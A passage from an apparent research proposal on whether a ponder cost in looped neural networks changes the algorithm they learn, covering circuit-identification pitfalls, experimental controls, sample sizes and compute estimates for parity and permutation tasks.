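The speed-prior argument is another reason to treat merged steps as the same algorithm. If a network does unwanted reasoning, merging its steps lowers the ponder cost but removes none of that reasoning.

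The chunked scan's step function has to handle four bits at once, which the serial scan's couldn't do. It needs a rule for 16 four-bit patterns instead of a rule for one bit, and it might memorise the patterns or handle them by counting. The parity of the first five bits, which the serial scan holds after step 5, need not exist anywhere in the chunked scan. The two scans could also fail on different inputs if training left one of the 16 patterns poorly learned.

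Godara and colleagues use a definition of "the same computation" that makes the disagreement more precise. Let f and g be the step functions of two networks, and let h be a relabelling that matches each state of the first with one state of the second. The networks compute in the same way if

h(f(x)) = g(h(x))

for every state x. In other words, taking a step and then relabelling gives the same result as relabelling and then taking a step. Relabelling can't change how many steps a run takes to finish, so a serial scan and a chunked scan are different computations under this definition. But the chunked scan is the same computation as four steps of the serial scan, if we compare them only at every fourth bit.

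The definition must limit what counts as a relabelling. If each state also included the input string, we could match the chunked scan's state after each step with the tree's state after the same step on the same string. This would satisfy the equation, so even the chunked scan and the tree would count as the same. Godara and colleagues search only within a chosen family of relabellings, and the result depends on that choice.

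Morrison (2024), in *Algorithms for Neural Networks*, proposes defining an algorithm by what transfers in later learning. He doubts that most networks have parts that correspond to the steps of an algorithm, so rather than look for them, he would retrain the network on related tasks and measure how quickly it learns them.

Morrison's example is a network that turns 1, 2, 3 and 4 into 4, 6, 8 and 10. It might double the number and add two, or add one and double the result. The first method needs only one change to compute 4x + 2, and the second needs only one change to compute 4(x + 1). Morrison trained two small networks on this task from different starting weights, then retrained them on six variations. One network learned the variations close to the first method faster, and the other learned those close to the second faster. By his definition, they had learned different algorithms.

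The same approach could test the disputed question of whether merging steps produces a new algorithm in Morrison's sense. One new task might be to give the number of ones modulo 3. A serial scan would need to change only its rule for reading a 1, but a chunked scan that had memorised its patterns would have to relearn up to 16 of them. Another task might be to divide the string into blocks of four and give the parity of the number of blocks that contain at least two ones. This should suit the chunked scan because it already handles such blocks as units. If the penalised network was relatively faster on the second task and the unpenalised one on the first, merging would have produced a new algorithm. If both networks showed the same pattern, it would not have.

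Morrison acknowledges that, under this definition, the algorithm depends partly on the learning rule and the training data, but he argues that this is less objectionable than it may seem. The conditions of retraining therefore matter when testing the effect of a ponder cost. A penalised network starts with a halting unit that stops early, which could slow its learning on any new task that needs more steps. The researcher would have to switch off both networks' halting units and give each network enough steps. Otherwise, the difference in learning speed might come only from when the networks stop.

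## How far the comparison can be trusted, and the controls it needs

A circuit test checks whether a network behaves as a proposed algorithm predicts. If several algorithms predict the same behaviour, a researcher could explain two networks differently even though they run the same algorithm, and wrongly report that the ponder cost changed it. The comparison can also mislead if the two networks' setups differ in anything besides the ponder cost.

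### Many explanations for one small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested whether the usual criteria single out one explanation. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute the exclusive or (parity) of two bits. The network was small enough that they could search it exhaustively for circuits.

One search started from the circuit. The researchers tried every sub-network and kept the 85 that still computed the right answer on their own. They then looked for ways to read each circuit's units as logic gates that fitted the values the units took. Each circuit had 536 such readings on average, for a total of 45,543 explanations.

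The other search started from the algorithm. Exclusive or can be computed in several ways, such as "at least one bit is 1, but not both" and "the first bit is 1 and the second isn't, or the reverse". Méloux and colleagues took two candidate algorithms and looked for units that could correspond to their intermediate gates. They accepted a match only if copying the units' values from one run to another always changed the output as the algorithm predicted. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

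Wider networks had far more explanations. When each hidden layer grew from two units to five, the median count rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm-first search. No network had exactly one reading, and fewer than 2% had exactly one match. The counts fell when a network had to compute up to four gates at once, perhaps because this left fewer spare units.

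These numbers make the problem look worse than it is for ponder costs. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible even if they only place the same algorithm in different units, whereas whether an algorithm has been shortened, merged or replaced depends on what the network stores between steps. Still, it is worrying that two different algorithms both passed a patching test perfectly. A study of ponder costs should therefore use the narrowest step function that reliably learns the task, and keep its width the same at every penalty.

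Larger networks seem to have the same problem. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports structurally different circuits that do the same job in language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven defensible choices in the analysis and got circuits that were not interchangeable. This is worse, because the conclusion then depends on the choice of method. The results also depend on the size of the parts that make up a circuit. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports that circuits made of whole components look much the same for unrelated tasks, while circuits made of single neurons vary from input to input within one task.

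*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports that alternative circuits are common when a language model is unsure of its answer and less common when it is confident. If the same holds for small networks, a ponder cost that makes a network less confident could make its algorithm harder to identify. Researchers should therefore compare networks with similar confidence and accuracy.

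### Maps that can fit anything

To test whether a network implements an algorithm, a researcher needs an alignment map, which translates the network's state into the quantities that the algorithm uses. The map has to be reversible so that the researcher can change one quantity and convert the result back into a state. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if the map can be arbitrarily complicated, any algorithm for a task fits any network that solves the task, under a few conditions. The main conditions are that each state retains enough information to recover the input, and that every layer has at least one state leading to each possible answer.

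Suppose a looped network still carries all 16 bits of a string in its state after step 2. A complicated map can compute the parity of the first eight bits from that state, which makes the network appear to hold the parity itself. When the researcher swaps in the opposite parity, the map can convert the result into whatever state makes the network give the predicted answer. The patching test then succeeds even though the map, not the network, computed the parity.

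Sutter and colleagues found that training can produce such maps in practice. They tested language models with 31 to 410 million parameters on a task that requires working out which of two named people receives something. With a complicated map, the proposed algorithm fitted perfectly even in models with random weights. It also fitted the two smallest models after training, though less well, even though those models never learned the task. The largest model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, but the algorithm fitted nearly as well before then as afterwards.

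On a simpler task, which asks whether two pairs of items are both equal or both unequal, one proposed algorithm never did better than chance. Sutter and colleagues think their map was too small, so a larger one might have fitted. A failed fit is therefore also hard to interpret if researchers haven't fixed the map's size in advance.

### Narrowing the candidates

The most direct reply is to restrict the maps. When Sutter and colleagues allowed only linear maps, which can rotate the state but not compute new quantities from it, the fit improved during training at roughly the same rate as the model's accuracy. We would expect this if the map reflected something the model had learned. But the linear fit was sometimes better than the model's accuracy, and they have no formal argument for preferring linear maps.

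Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, give an example of what the restriction does for parity. They describe a small pairwise tree that outputs 1 when four bits contain an even number of ones. It checks whether bits 1 and 2 match, checks whether bits 3 and 4 match, and then compares the two results. They also show that a reversible recoding connects this circuit to one that keeps the result for bits 1 and 2 but replaces the result for bits 3 and 4 with the result for all four bits.

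After one step, both circuits hold the same information, since either pair of results determines the other, but one holds two partial results and the other already holds the answer. A researcher who allows any recoding can't tell which circuit a network uses. Allowing only linear maps rules out this recoding if the network stores each parity as a separate number, 1 for even and −1 for odd. The parity of all four bits is then the product of the two numbers, which a linear map can't compute.

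Linear maps can miss quantities that a network stores in a nonlinear form, as linear probes sometimes did in the permutation models of Li and colleagues. For a looped network, researchers can also require the same map after every step. This makes the map less likely to produce spurious results, but it may be too strict, since Ibrahimli and colleagues needed a separate probe for each step of their addition networks. It is safest to fix a small set of maps before looking at the networks and report the result for each.

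Researchers can also test whether a map predicts the effects of interventions not used to fit it. Sutter and colleagues' complicated maps failed when the test sentences contained new names, which suggests that the maps had partly memorised the old ones. Geiger and colleagues likewise argue that the choice of which maps to allow is best explored together with generalisation and prediction. On 16-bit parity, the first eight bits form 256 patterns, so a researcher could fit the map on half of them and test it on the rest. A harder test is to fit the map by patching one intermediate result at a time, then use it to predict what happens when two change at once.

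Prediction is not sufficient, because a complicated map could learn to compute parity from the raw bits and would then succeed on new strings too. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends running the same analysis on networks that can't contain the mechanism. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the emotions in the photographs. The paper produces a similar result with an untrained language model: a probe could use the model's states to predict better than chance whether a film review was positive.

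For a looped network, the equivalent control is to randomize the step function's weights and leave everything else unchanged. If the map still shows a chunked scan, it would show one in any network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also suggests testing partly trained checkpoints, which can show whether a result appears as the network learns the task or was already there. The paper calls the comparison with random networks a low bar, because passing it only shows that training mattered.

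A stronger check uses networks whose algorithm is already known. Geiger and colleagues set the weights of a small network by hand so that it runs the four-bit tree. Two of its units are equal exactly when bits 1 and 2 match, and two others when bits 3 and 4 match. A researcher could build looped networks that run a serial scan, a chunked scan, a tree and a count, and rotate their states at random so that nobody can read the results off single units. The researcher could then measure how often the tests identify each algorithm correctly. Built networks are tidier than trained ones, so the tests would do better on them than on trained networks. Networks trained to produce known intermediate results, as Altabaa and colleagues did for linked equations, would be a more realistic test.

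A comparison can work without a unique explanation of each network, as long as the tests separate a few candidates and make errors equally often in both groups. Tests that mislabel 10% of the networks in each group make a real difference between the groups look smaller, but they don't create one. An error rate that depends on the penalty could create a false difference. A penalised network that stops after four steps gives a researcher only four states to check, while a network that takes 16 steps gives 16, so a wrong explanation of the penalised network is more likely to pass the tests. The built networks should therefore cover the whole range of step counts, to show whether the tests are less accurate on networks that take few steps.

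Researchers also have to choose their categories before seeing the results. McCracken and colleagues point out that the Clock and the Pizza can coexist in one network, so the categories should include "mixed". Researchers should also decide beforehand whether a change from one to the other counts as a new algorithm.

### Five meanings of "without a ponder cost"

The published experiments use several baselines that have no ordinary ponder cost, and they differ in what they train.

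| Baseline | Halting unit | Answers that training scores | Direct pressure on the number of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of steps | no | the last one | none, since the number is fixed |
| Equal loss weights, no halting | no | all, equally | none |
| ACT with τ = 0 | yes | the weighted average | none |
| PonderNet with β = 0 | yes | all, by stopping probability | none |
| PonderNet with a uniform prior | yes | all, by stopping probability | towards a spread over all steps |

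Training a network with a fixed number of steps, as in the addition experiment of Ibrahimli and colleagues, removes the halting unit and the scoring of early answers as well as the ponder penalty. Weighting the loss equally across steps restores the scoring of early answers but not the halting unit.

Setting the penalty strength to zero removes only the ponder cost in ACT, because τ multiplies nothing else. In PonderNet, β also multiplies the bonus for keeping the stopping time uncertain. Without that bonus, the halting unit can settle early in training on a single stopping step, which ends exploration of the others. A difference between β = 0 and β = 0.01 could then come from the loss of exploration rather than the absence of a ponder cost.

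A uniform prior avoids this problem. For a network with at most T steps, its KL term is ln T − H(p), where H(p) is the entropy of the stopping time. This term rewards uncertainty about when to stop but doesn't penalize each step. A geometric prior with the same β adds a fixed penalty per expected step and changes nothing else in the loss, so comparing networks trained with the two priors is a good way to test the effect of that penalty.

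The usual way of cutting off the geometric prior spoils the comparison. Popescu and colleagues allow six loops and give all the leftover probability to the last one. With λp at 0.3, the prior probabilities for the six loops are 30%, 21%, 15%, 10%, 7% and 17%. The KL term therefore penalizes stopping at loop six less than stopping at loop three, so a network could lower its penalty by taking more steps. Scaling up the first six geometric probabilities by the same factor, so that they add up to one, keeps the penalty for each extra step constant.

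### Failed runs and untrained steps

Penalties also change which runs learn the task. Suppose 100 networks train without a penalty and all succeed, 40 by counting and 60 by scanning. With a penalty, the same 40 still count, but 50 of the 60 scanning networks collapse to one step and fail. A researcher who analyses only the successful networks finds that counting has risen from 40% to 80%, although no network has switched from scanning to counting.

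This could easily happen. Graves's networks made more errors at high penalties, and every ACT and PonderNet version that Wang and colleagues trained on a frozen language model collapsed to one loop. Keeping failed runs in the total fixes the problem. In the example, 40 of the 100 runs in each group learn to count, so the apparent effect disappears. It still matters if a penalty eliminates one algorithm, but that is a different effect from replacing it with another.

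Some apparent failures occur because the network stops at the wrong loop. *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* therefore reports accuracy both at the loop the stopping rule picks and at any loop. A penalised network that does badly on the first measure and well on the second may have a working algorithm and a bad halting unit, so it should stay in the circuit analysis.

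A ponder cost also moves the training signal to earlier steps, which can change the step function by itself. This shift is part of the overall effect of adding a ponder cost, but it is a confound when the question is whether networks restructure because steps are penalised. To separate the effect of the penalty from that of the earlier signal, the researcher can record the penalised network's average stopping probabilities throughout training, then train a second network with no halting unit and use those probabilities as its loss weights. If the second network learns the same algorithm, the placement of the training signal was enough to produce it.

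### The experiment

The core experiment trains one architecture at four penalty levels, one of them zero, with the same seeds at each level. PonderNet with the uniform and rescaled geometric priors would suit this, with β held constant and λp varied. The highest penalty should cut ponder time substantially without making most runs fail, and finding it takes some trial runs. All the networks then go through the same tests, with the halting units switched off and the rules for labelling an algorithm fixed in advance.

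Another control group of networks has no halting unit, and its step counts are set in advance to match the penalised networks' mean. If the penalised networks average 4.2 steps, the controls take four steps on 80% of training examples and five on the rest. This tests whether limiting the number of steps is enough to produce the faster algorithm, or whether the network needs a reward for finishing early. Training should also score the controls' early answers, using the recorded loss weights, so that scoring doesn't become a second difference between the groups.

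The best control for shortening is to take the networks trained at zero penalty, freeze everything except the halting unit, and train a new halting unit with the penalty on. Since the step function can't change, this can only shorten the algorithm. Suppose the unpenalised networks take 16 steps, the new halting units bring this down to 13 at the same accuracy, and networks trained with the penalty from the start take 4. Stopping early then accounts for three of the 12 saved steps, and a different step function has to account for most of the other nine.

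This reasoning needs a good halting unit, because a poor one would make shortening look less effective than it is. Popescu and colleagues fitted new units to frozen networks they had trained with fixed loss weights. The units nearly matched the accuracy of the last loop at a much lower average depth. Units trained with PonderNet's loss were better than units trained to predict whether another loop was worthwhile, which tended to stop later. The researcher can also calculate a limit without a halting unit by finding, for each input, the earliest step after which the answer stays right.

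If the frozen control takes as few steps as the penalised network, shortening is enough to explain the saving. But the penalised network could have learned a different algorithm of the same length, so the circuit tests are still necessary.

Comparing checkpoints from the same training run removes the difference between seeds. In the experiments of Moosa and colleagues, ponder time first rose and then fell while accuracy held steady. A researcher could save a network just before the fall and again after it, and test whether the intermediate results have changed. But a network's algorithm can also change without a penalty, as when a Clock gradually replaced a Pizza-like pattern in one of Zhong and colleagues' networks. A better control is to train a network without a penalty until it works, copy it, and continue training one copy with the penalty and the other without. Any change that appears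 in both copies is not an effect of the penalty.

The researcher should run the whole experiment on two tasks: parity, and combining a sequence of even permutations of five objects. Parity allows every kind of restructuring, including a count that takes about one step. For the permutation task, nobody knows a constant-depth shortcut that works at every length. A ponder cost could still lead to larger chunks or a tree, but a network that seems to need only one step at length 64 would point to an error in the tests or the data. Patching is also more informative on the permutation task. A patch that breaks a parity network produces the predicted answer half the time by chance. With 60 possible permutations, this happens less than 2% of the time if the broken network guesses evenly.

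Networks are harder to train on the permutation task. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, only 8 of 22 networks with one loop per input learned it from random weights. At that rate, a researcher would need about 63 runs to get 23 working networks. Training first on pairs of permutations would probably help, because it made their training succeed on the full set of 120 permutations of five objects.

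### How many networks

Two of the five GPT-2 models that Li and colleagues trained with gradually longer sequences learned the plain scan, so 40% is a plausible share for one algorithm without a ponder cost. If a ponder cost raised that share to 80%, the most likely result with five networks in each group would be two networks using the algorithm without the cost and four with it. But even if the ponder cost had no effect, six such networks out of ten would split at least that unevenly between the groups 52% of the time. Many of the experiments on looped networks used three to five seeds, which is too few to detect even this large an effect.

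The standard formula for comparing two shares gives the number of networks needed in each group:

n = [1.96 · √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 · √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

p₁ and p₂ are the two shares, and p̄ is their average. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With p₁ = 0.4 and p₂ = 0.8, the formula gives (1.96 × 0.693 + 0.84 × 0.632)² / 0.16 = 22.3, so each group needs 23 networks. A correction for small samples raises this to 28.

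| Situation | Networks per group |
|---|---|
| Share rises from 40% to 80% | 23 |
| The same, with three penalties each compared with zero | 30 |
| The same as the first row, but the tests mislabel 10% of networks | 37 |
| Share rises from 40% to 60% | 97 |

The third row shows how errors in identifying algorithms affect the sample size. If the tests mislabel one network in ten, true shares of 40% and 80% appear as 42% and 74%, and the smaller gap takes more networks to detect. Without these errors, each group would need 14 fewer networks.

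The comparison between copied networks needs slightly fewer, because the two networks in each pair share a training history. If the penalised copy changes its algorithm and the unpenalised copy doesn't in six pairs, and the reverse never happens, chance alone would produce such a one-sided result about 3% of the time. If the penalty changes the algorithm in 40% of pairs, 19 pairs give a better than 80% chance of seeing at least six changes. This assumes that the unpenalised copies keep their algorithm, which can be checked in the experiment.

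### Compute and analyst time

Four penalty levels and the fixed-step control make five groups. With 23 networks per group and two tasks, that is 230 networks.

The computing would cost roughly $1,300 if an hour on one graphics processor costs $2. This estimate assumes a step function the size of Popescu and colleagues', with four layers of width 512 and about 12.6 million weights, running for 16 loops on 16 inputs. Training takes about six operations per weight, per input position and per loop, so 50,000 training steps on batches of 256 strings would take about 2.5 × 10¹⁷ operations per network. A processor that sustains 30 trillion operations a second would train one network in 2.3 hours and all 230 in about 530 hours. The copied networks and new halting units might add a quarter to that total, and eight processors could finish the work in under four days. Trial runs, longer sequences and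 inefficient hardware could multiply the cost several times without making it expensive by the standards of the field.

The computing would take less than a week. Analyst time is harder to estimate, but it is clearly the bottleneck. If a skilled researcher needed two working days to reverse-engineer each network by hand, 230 networks would take 460 working days, or about two years. Automating the tests would reduce this a great deal. It might take two months to build the tests and check them on networks with known algorithms, about six weeks to inspect each trained network for an hour, and another five weeks to analyze a dozen networks fully by hand. The total would still be more than four months.

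Adding processors would therefore do little to speed up the study, but a reliable automatic way to label algorithms would help a lot. If the budget is too small for all 230 networks, it is better to drop penalty levels than seeds. A study with only the zero-penalty group, one penalty group and the fixed-step control would need 138 networks and could still detect a rise from 40% to 80%. Keeping every group but cutting each to ten networks would not detect that rise reliably.
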